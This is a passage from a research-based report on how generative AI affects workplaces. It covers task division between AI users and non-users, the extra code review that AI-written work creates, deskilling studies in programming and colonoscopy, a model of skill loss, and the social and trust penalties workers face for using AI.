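The power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.21. Even with unlimited code, output would reach only 1.26, because the amount of human work limits it.

People may not use the extra software either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The apps may be poor, or people may take a while to discover them. The study doesn't measure quality directly and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. It is still the best reason to doubt that workers who don't use AI are as far behind as they look in the activity counts.

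### Dividing work between a user and a non-user

A worker who doesn't use AI can be slower at some tasks and still be the right person for others. Suppose A uses AI and drafts a report in two hours, while B works without it and takes four. Each needs two hours for a client meeting, including preparation and notes. Both work eight hours a day, and four client meetings have to take place today.

| Who takes the four meetings | Reports A writes | Reports B writes | Total |
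|---|---|---|---|
| B takes all four | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Two each | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A takes all four | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The team gets the most done when B takes all the meetings. A and B are equally fast at meetings, but in the time one meeting takes, A could write a whole report and B only half of one. Economists say that B has a comparative advantage in meetings, because he gives up less other work to do them.

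B may benefit from this. Clients learn his name, and a senior manager who joins the call will see him handle it, while A's reports may go out under someone else's signature. In another firm, the reports might go to the board and the meetings might be routine, and then A would get noticed instead.

Now suppose AI also halves the time A needs for a meeting by preparing her briefing and writing up the notes. She takes one hour and B still takes two. A meeting now takes either of them as long as half a report, so the team finishes four reports however they split the meetings. B no longer has a comparative advantage in either task, and he takes twice as long as A at both. His work still adds to the total, but if they earn the same salary, each report or meeting costs the firm twice as much when he does it.

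If AI improved further and cut A's meetings to 45 minutes, the best division of work would reverse. In the time a meeting took her, A could write less than half a report, so she should take the meetings and B should write the reports, even though he writes them half as fast as she does. Comparative advantage only determines how to divide work among a firm's existing workers. It does not guarantee that B gets good work or that the firm will keep him.

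The example leaves out quality. B may be better in meetings because he has read every contract himself, and A's drafts may contain mistakes that B's do not. The example also depends on the team always needing another report. If the team needs only two a day, A can finish early, and B's slowness matters less.

The hours A needs also include the time she spends instructing the AI and checking what it writes. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) assumes that the main thing a worker gives up to use AI is her own time and attention. In its model, a tool is worth using only if it produces more for each hour of supervision than the worker could produce in that hour. Even then, it may not be worth using if the tasks it does well matter little in the job.

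This suggests that assignments could reinforce differences in use. If B's manager gives him mostly meetings, a drafting tool will save him little time, so he has less reason to learn it. After a year he may look like someone who refuses to use AI, when he has had few chances to use it at work.

### Do managers assign work by AI use?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether managers divide work this way. The closest is an employer survey, probably from 2024, that the online education company DeepLearning.AI described in *Knowledge Workers Embrace AI*. Respondents reported that junior candidates with AI skills were more likely to be hired and to receive more responsibility, but the survey did not follow any team to see who received which assignment.

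The studies of output offer some indirect evidence on whether managers move work between colleagues. Dillon and colleagues found no sign that Copilot users took on new responsibilities, but their experiment ended in 2024. In a study by He and colleagues, managers had the largest proportional gain, with pull requests rising by about 86% after they started using AI. The researchers think managers who had written little code were going back to it. That is a change in who does what, but the managers may have chosen it themselves. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots created new tasks for some workers, which is also different from a manager reassigning work.

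A better test would compare assignments from before and after some members of a team began to use AI, to see whether urgent, difficult or prestigious cases moved towards users or away from them. Many support centres and software teams have the records this requires, because their systems log who received each case. Until someone does this, claims that non-users get worse or better work are predictions from theory.

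### Who checks what AI produces?

The evidence is much stronger on how one worker's use of AI changes a colleague's tasks. When somebody writes more with AI, somebody else often has to check more. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) describes this with a model in which less expert workers use AI for tasks beyond their own knowledge and senior experts check the results. For each task, an expert spends:

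time to check + (chance of an error × time to correct it)

If checking a report takes 15 minutes, one report in five contains an error, and correcting an error takes an hour, the expert spends an average of 27 minutes per report. If A saved two hours by drafting the report with AI, the firm still saves 93 minutes. But A's record shows the two hours saved, while the expert's shows 27 minutes less for her own work. The model assumes that experts check everything, but firms often don't have everything checked.

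Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found a similar shift in open-source software, which anyone can help to write. They studied Microsoft-owned projects after the June 2021 preview launch of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages at first, so they compared projects in those languages with projects in others.

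In the programming languages that Copilot supported, the least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The experienced core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests also needed slightly more rework before the projects accepted them. The study compared programming languages rather than people who did and didn't use Copilot, and the 2021 tool was far weaker than today's. Even so, a tool that mainly helped the least active contributors seems to have changed how the experienced ones spent their time.

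At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The company also handed much of the checking to AI, and by the end 84% of pull requests received an automated review.

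The most detailed account of reviewers' experience of this comes from a large multinational software company. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Among developers who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said easier. Almost half (49%) said that code authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said less often.

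The nature of reviewing has also changed. In the survey, 71% agreed that they now paid more attention to the purpose and design of a change than to small faults, which many interviewees welcomed. But 62% said that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and 56% felt more mentally drained. One interviewee, whose comments went straight into the author's AI tool, said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs." If reviews no longer teach junior developers much, both they and the reviewers lose out.

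Survey respondents were less negative than interviewees on some points. More of them said that authors had become more respectful of their time than said authors had become less so. They saw no clear change in how often they found problems that the author should have caught. Only about 9% of the people the researchers emailed gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

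In the same survey, 82% of these reviewers had themselves used AI for reviewing, and most of them believed it improved the quality of their reviews. But using AI did not make it easier to keep up. So in software the extra checking seems to depend more on experience and responsibility than on whether someone uses AI, and a senior developer who writes all her own code by hand would face the same review queue.

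How much work a reviewer has to do depends partly on the developer who submits the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents wanted a clear reason for an AI-written change, evidence that someone had tested it, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later, but they did not reject AI-written changes on principle. Where these were missing, the reviewer had to supply them. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A developer who tests and explains what the AI wrote can spare her colleagues much of this work, though she saves less time herself.

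Other accounts support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reports that developers spent more effort reviewing colleagues' AI-assisted work and that their total workload did not fall. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) collects forum posts in which developers complain about long AI-written changes and describe how they limit the burden, for example by refusing to review anything over 500 lines. People who post about a problem are likely to have it worse than most, so the posts illustrate the burden but don't show how common it is.

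Outside software, the evidence is mostly from surveys. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, found that 41% of US workers used AI at work and that 44% of those users described their own output as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content. Somebody presumably has to fix or tolerate that output, but the figure doesn't show who. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), half of AI users named checking the quality of AI output as a skill that was becoming more important. Microsoft sells AI tools, and its survey covered users' opinions but didn't identify who did the checking.

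If checking becomes a larger part of office work, it could be either high-status or low-status work. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) compares it with jobs in which people supervise machines. Operators in nuclear power stations and aerospace do demanding, well-paid work, while people who monitor automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. An experienced contract administrator who decides whether an AI-drafted clause is safe to sign might gain influence, but one who spends the day correcting formatting in colleagues' AI drafts probably would not.

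## Who loses skills, the workers who use AI or those who do not?

To judge whether an AI-drafted clause is safe to sign, contract administrators need knowledge that most of them gained by drafting clauses themselves. Those who leave the drafting to AI get less of that practice. Researchers have mostly tested the effect on skills by giving people AI for a short time, taking it away and measuring how well they do alone.

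### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. All wrote code at least weekly, and more than half had done so for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that would write the whole solution on request. The other half could only search the web. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

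The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it, and probably learned more because they had to work out the causes themselves.

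AI did not clearly save time either. The difference in average time was small enough to be due to chance, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
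| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

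The groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest average score let the AI write the code, as the delegators did, and then spent a few minutes asking how it worked. People who copied the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so understanding the code seems to matter more than typing it.

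Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It also tested whether people acquire a skill, not whether they lose one they have. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users have to do even less with agents.

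In one pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers eventually recruited participants elsewhere and recorded their screens. Studies without such close monitoring may count some secret users as non-users.

### Giving up sooner without the tool

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the US. Two used fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading questions from a college entrance exam. Some participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given each fraction problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the same last three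 problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

| Last three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment exaggerates the gap between participants who had AI and those who did not. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI could solve those problems for people who were bad at fractions, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was small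 enough to be due to chance.

In the repeat, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems. The 27% who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the AI. This fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but here too people chose how to use the tool. Those who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%. Leaving it unused would not have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start.

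People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, but those who had asked for answers had practised less than the others and may also have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect the task to take less time, and doing it alone then feels harder. If so, an administrator whose chatbot is down may still know how to draft a letter but put it off until the tool comes back. The effect could be weaker at work, where skipping a letter has consequences, than in the experiment, where pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

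Shen and Tamkin also cite two studies closer to office work. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement disappeared when they went on to other tasks alone. Wiles and colleagues described AI as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data analysis with it but not after losing it. People in both studies produced better work without learning how to do it, which does not necessarily mean they lost any skills.

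### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on experienced workers concerns a different kind of AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced a system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days and switched it off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

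Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.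 Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, and thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

Two further results support these doubts. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the lower rate.

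A later trial in Norway followed doctors for longer (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

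| Found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced group is harder to judge because its doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could hide a loss, and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

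*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in doctors' performance when they did colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, while weaker ones stayed the same. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

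Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy unlikely, but they are less reassuring about chatbots. A doctor with a polyp detector still steers the camera and examines the bowel, so she practises her skill every time she uses the AI, while an administrator who asks a chatbot for a finished letter does not practise writing.

### Output now or skill later

Short experiments cannot show how ten years of AI use would affect a worker. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, explore this with a mathematical model. In the model, somebody decides how much of a worker's job to do with AI, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). This share is u, and the worker's output is:

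output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

S is her skill, measured by what she would produce without AI. The first half of the formula is the work she does herself, and the second half is what she gets from the AI. α is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same whoever uses it, and β is how much more a skilled user gets out of it. A letter that follows a template has a high α and a low β, because a beginner gets nearly as good a letter as an expert. Advice on a client's strategy has a low α and a high β. γ represents diminishing returns, which arise because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

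Her skill then changes every year by:

change in S = κ × (potential × (1 − u) − S)

A worker's potential is the highest skill she could reach, and κ is how fast she learns and forgets. Her skill always moves towards a level that depends on how much of the work she still does herself. If she does half of it with AI, her skill settles at half her potential.

Using more AI raises output immediately but lowers skill later, so the best choice depends on how much the person deciding cares about the future. Because the gains come first, even someone who foresees the loss of skill may choose AI and end up with lower output than before.

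Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay three years, and so discounts the future by 33% a year, with a worker who plans ten years ahead and discounts it by 10%. They set α to 0.8, β to 1.3, κ to 0.3 and the worker's potential to 1. They don't state γ for this case, but a value of 1 reproduces their results.

Suppose the worker starts at her full potential, so that without AI she produces 1. The manager would have her use AI for 29.2% of the work, and at first her output is:

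0.708 × 1 + (0.8 + 1.3 × 1 − 0.292) × 0.292 = 1.24

That is 24% more than before. But she practises less, and her skill gradually falls to 0.745. The manager now finds it best to use slightly less AI, 25.5%, and her output settles at:

0.745 × 0.745 + (0.8 + 1.3 × 0.745 − 0.255) × 0.255 = 0.94

She now produces 6% less than she did before AI. The same calculation with the worker in charge gives a milder result.

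| Compared with never using AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Output at first | 15% higher | 24% higher |
| Output after three years | 5% higher | 5% higher |
| Output in the long run | 1% lower | 6% lower |
| Skill in the long run | 14% lower | 25% lower |

Under the manager's plan, output falls below its original level during the fifth year, by which time a manager with a three-year horizon has probably moved on. The worker takes the weaker skill with her to her next job.

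Caosun and Aral use "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker would have been better off over her whole career without AI. This case falls just short. If she discounts the future by 10% a year and cares only about output, a career without AI is worth 10 and one under the manager's plan 10.07, because the early gains slightly outweigh the later losses. It would be a trap if her skill had an extra value to her of at least about 4% of what it produces, for instance because it lets her change employers.

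### Why a gap between colleagues can become permanent

When β is below 1, AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, and Caosun and Aral's model can then produce a permanent skill gap between colleagues. In their example, potential is 5, α is 2.5, β is 0.3 and γ is 1. The share of AI that maximizes today's output is then 1.25 − 0.35 × S, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

A junior worker with a skill of 1.5, for example, does best with AI for 72.5% of her work, which leaves 27.5% for practice. Her skill therefore moves towards 27.5% of 5, or about 1.4, which is below its current level. As it falls, she needs the AI more and practises less, until the AI does everything and her skill reaches zero.

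A colleague with a skill of 2 uses AI for 55% of his work. His skill moves towards 45% of his full potential of 5, or 2.25, so it rises. As he improves he uses AI less, until he reaches his full potential and no longer uses it. The skill level that divides workers who improve from those who decline is about 1.67. The paper's chart lists a discount rate of 10%, but this dividing line matches a decision-maker who gives no weight to future skill.

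In the model, the dividing line is higher when the decision-maker is more impatient. A worker slightly above the line when she decides for herself may fall below it when her manager decides, so a small difference in their incentives can determine whether she becomes an expert or loses the skill completely.

This complicates the finding that AI helps novices most. In the model, a tool that brings beginners close to experts in their first months can widen the gap between them over the years.

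The model's conclusions depend on strong assumptions. Caosun and Aral chose its numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. They assume that using AI never teaches the worker anything, although Shen and Tamkin's most curious users learned a good deal. They also assume that a worker who relies on AI completely ends up with no skill, but few adults would forget how to write a letter. The model is more believable about the direction of the effect than about its size. It also suggests that arranging work so that the result depends on the worker's judgement could reduce the loss of skill. A junior lawyer, for example, could write her own analysis before seeing the AI's version.

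### What non-users keep and what they miss

In the experiments, people who worked without AI did better on the unaided tests, and in the model a worker who never uses AI keeps his full skill. The administrator who writes his own letters therefore has less reason to worry about losing that ability.

A worker who does not use AI may not learn how to work with it, including which tasks to hand over, how to describe them and where the tool tends to go wrong. Caosun and Aral accept that a programmer who delegates routine coding may become better at designing systems or judging AI output, and that these gains could outweigh the loss of coding skill. Their model does not include these gains.

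How far behind a non-user falls depends on whether directing AI is a separate skill or mostly a matter of knowing the job. Caosun and Aral cite Sarkar (2026), which found that experienced developers who used AI agents got results closer to what they wanted. A non-user who knows contracts thoroughly might catch up quickly, because he can already tell a good clause from a bad one.

But experts don't always benefit from the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been less enthusiastic about software meant to improve their work, though they may also have had little room to improve.

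People can also use AI for months without learning much. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they kept almost none of that gain after losing it, once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. In Japan, only the doctors who were already good improved. If office work is similar, workers who wait to use AI may not miss much learning, especially since the tools keep changing.

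The larger risk for him is that his skill becomes obsolete, because colleagues with AI can produce similar letters more cheaply. But his skill could gain value if most of his colleagues stopped practising. Few people could then draft without AI, and Caosun and Aral note that this scarcity would change what the skill is worth.

The accountants whose company replaced their automated package show how this might happen. While the package ran, knowing how to do the work by hand seemed worth little, but then the company suddenly needed that skill. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, describes the same risk in hospitals that lose their AI to a cyberattack or an IT failure.

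An employer will pay more for unaided skill only if it can see who has it. A letter from someone who understands the contract can look the same as one from someone who only forwarded the AI's draft. Caosun and Aral suggest that firms occasionally test staff without AI or ask them to explain their reasoning. Without such checks, employers may not notice the non-user's advantage until the tool fails.

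### Will lost skill return, and will it matter?

The Norwegian results can be read in two ways. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland was temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped completely. It is also possible that the Polish doctors had not lost any skill. Caosun and Aral's model assumes that workers who stop using AI regain half of their lost skill in about 2.3 years. In that time, the worker under the short-sighted manager would go from 0.745 back to about 0.87, but the speed is an assumption and could be quite different in a real job. The programmers who never learned Trio have no lost skill to recover and would have to learn it from the beginning.

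It is also unclear whether short experiments predict the effect of years of work. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and say the effect might fade or build up over time. Two longer studies that Caosun and Aral cite suggest the effect can last. Students who learned with ChatGPT remembered less of the material 45 days later, and a year-long study of cancer specialists found that their judgement gradually dulled as they used AI to help with decisions. The Japanese colonoscopy study, however, found no decline in three years. Workers have more reason to learn than paid volunteers do, since they will meet the same kind of problem again and may have to answer for their mistakes, but deadlines can make it tempting to accept the AI's first answer.

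Better tools could make some lost skills unimportant. In the worked example, a worker who had no skill left and relied entirely on AI would produce more than she once did alone only if α rose from 0.8 to more than 2. Even then, she might find it harder to change jobs or to notice when the AI was wrong.

Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, says that if AI finds more cancers, it may not matter that doctors find fewer by themselves. But he adds that an AI with a systematic fault could make the same mistake in a great many patients, and doctors who had stopped looking carefully might not catch it.

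## Does using AI raise or lower a worker's standing with colleagues and managers?

Colleagues can rarely test a person's skill, so they judge it partly by how she works. If they learn that a chatbot drafted her letter, they may think less of her than if she had written the same letter alone. This AI-use penalty is a lower rating of someone's competence, effort or trustworthiness because others know she used AI. Many experiments since 2025 have found such a penalty, though most asked people to judge strangers.

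### Lower ratings for the same work

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same short piece of Python code. Some read that the author had used AI and others that the author had not. Those who believed AI had helped rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger when the supposed author was a woman or an older worker.

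The experiment used the same code throughout, so it leaves out any effect AI might have on the quality of the work. If the same 9% penalty applied to better code, AI would have to raise the rating of an engineer's code by about 10% before the penalty for her to break even (1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1). If it improved her work by more than that, she could gain standing. Most experiments on this question also hold the work constant, so they can show that a penalty exists but not whether AI users lose standing on balance.

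Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with a total of 4,439 people, each of which is described in Dolan (2025), *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups.

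The two studies reached different conclusions about who suffers most. Reif and her co-authors found much the same penalty across 384 descriptions of employees that varied in age, gender and occupation. Acar's raters were engineers judging an engineer, so they may have applied a stereotype of their own profession, while Reif's read about many kinds of job.

*Judging AI at Work*, a conference paper from August 2026, offers some support for this explanation. In its experiment, people read a mock performance review of a man or woman who worked as an IT manager or a social media manager. In pretests, readers thought men in male-dominated jobs who used AI for generative tasks deserved higher pay and promotion, but they were more likely to think women in IT who did the same had an unfair advantage. The full study could turn out differently.

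### Whether a manager believes the worker

A manager also has to decide how far to take a worker's word. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested this with real money in a 2026 study in The Leadership Quarterly. Dolan (2026) describes their game in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*. Participants playing subordinates wrote a social media post to promote a university research platform. They could write it however they liked, and then reported how many minutes it had taken. Detection software classified each post as written by the worker, written by a language model or copied from someone else.

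Each manager learned how the software had classified a post but never saw the post. The manager could then either rely on the time the worker reported or pay to check it. The table gives the manager's bonus, assuming that the bonus after a check was the same whatever the check found.

| Manager's choice | Worker reported honestly | Worker exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the report | $1.50 | $0 |
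| Pay to check it | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The first experiment involved 392 full-time managers with an average of 10.5 years' supervisory experience. The chance that they would rely on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when a language model had written it and 11% when the worker had copied it.

A modest loss of confidence in AI users' honesty could change many managers' decisions, so the fall from 68% to 24% does not mean that managers thought only a quarter of AI users were honest. A manager who cares only about the bonus does better by relying on the report when the chance that it is honest is above two-thirds. At 70%, relying is worth $1.05 on average, slightly more than checking, but at 60% it is worth only $0.90. Still, managers also reported less trust in AI users on survey questions, and this gap remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional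 managers thought the worker was.

Two features of the game may have widened the gap. Someone who gets a post from ChatGPT in two minutes has more room to exaggerate than someone who spent twenty minutes writing it, so managers may have been suspicious because the temptation was greater, not because they thought AI users were less honest. Managers also learned of the AI use from software that checked for copying, which may have made it look like something the worker had been caught doing.

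The result held beyond that one experiment. Blizovsky (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence at Work Harms Managers' Trust*, an article in Hebrew, reports that the researchers ran five economic games and a field study in which academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students. Trust fell repeatedly, whether or not the task was important.

### Paying to punish AI users

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to reduce an AI user's pay. First, people in Britain counted how often a particular emoji appeared in each of five grids and earned £0.20 for every correct count. Most of them could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini that the researchers had confirmed was correct.

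Then 491 other people were given the chance to reduce the bonuses of workers who had counted all five grids correctly and earned the full £1.00. Each had £0.40 to spend or keep. Every penny they spent destroyed five pence of the worker's bonus, and nobody received the money. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of a worker who had used AI for all five grids, which would cost about seven pence. They destroyed more when the worker had used AI for more grids.

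Few office jobs resemble the task in this experiment. Nobody needed the emojis counted, so the workers had only their effort to offer, and pressing the button removed it. A client who needs a contract by Friday may care less about how the administrator produced it. Each participant also judged 13 workers in turn, and seeing different amounts of AI use may have encouraged them to punish heavy users more. The experiment is good evidence that people resent pay they think someone hasn't earned, but weaker evidence about how colleagues behave.

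*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (June 2026) found that coworkers gave a colleague less help when they took her work with AI as a sign that she depended on it. She might then use the chatbot even more, which would seem to confirm their view.

### Admitting it, hiding it or using less

Workers expect others to judge them more harshly for using AI. In another experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

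In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, trust fell in every experiment when somebody disclosed that they had used AI. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke attributes the fall to doubts about whether using AI is a legitimate way to do the work. On this account, a reader can be satisfied with a report and still think its author should not have used AI to produce it.

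Hiding AI use can seem sensible. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which people trusted and cooperated less with partners when they knew a language model was making the partners' decisions. When they could not be sure whether AI was involved, they behaved normally, and often secretly used AI themselves. Workers are also less open about using AI when they mistrust their organisation, according to a study by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers described in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*

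In the emoji experiment, some workers knew that others would see a record of how often they had used AI, while the rest only had to report their use themselves. People destroyed more of a worker's bonus when she said she had never used AI than when the record showed she hadn't, because they suspected her of lying. Heavy users who admitted their use lost less than those whose records showed it, perhaps because they got some credit for honesty. A heavy user may therefore do better to admit it than to let others find out.

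Some workers avoid being judged for using AI by using less of it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people who expected a human to assess their work used outside help half as often as people who expected an AI to assess it. The researchers detected outside help mainly from pasted text, which could have come from a chatbot or elsewhere. They connect the result with a 2024 study by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, in which people evaluating applications to a non-governmental organisation marked down cover letters that looked like ChatGPT's work, without being told to.

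### What workers give up when an evaluator is watching

The clearest evidence that workers hold back from using AI comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), a field experiment on the freelance platform Upwork in July 2025. Almog hired 450 US workers to sort images into categories for $10. For each image, a worker chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch. The system resembled the recommendation tools some radiologists use, not a chatbot. Workers knew that an HR specialist would assess them and that 30% would get a second job at double the pay.

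The specialist would see how many final answers each worker got right and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had instructions to pick the people likely to be most accurate on the same task with the same AI, so looking independent should not have improved their chances.

| | Evaluator could not see AI use | Evaluator could see AI use |
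|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answer, but that answer was no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to follow the AI, so their accuracy fell with no offsetting gain.

The workers were right to expect a penalty. Almog later rehired some workers to rate others, paying each rater according to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. The raters still marked people down for following the AI. They penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

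But the workers seem to have given up too many correct answers to avoid it. Those under observation made 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images and got 2.7 fewer answers right, which is nearly two correct answers lost for every three switches they passed up. For raters like these, a little more than one extra correct answer would have made up for three switches. So on average, the workers would have earned better ratings by following the AI as freely as those whose evaluator couldn't see it.

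Almog also studied what the workers feared. After the task, he let them choose whether public feedback on their profile would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average. Their job was to decide when to accept the AI's advice, and they thought accepting it too often would make them look unsure of themselves. They worried less about looking lazy, the trait that stands out in the studies by Reif's team.

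### When the penalty shrinks

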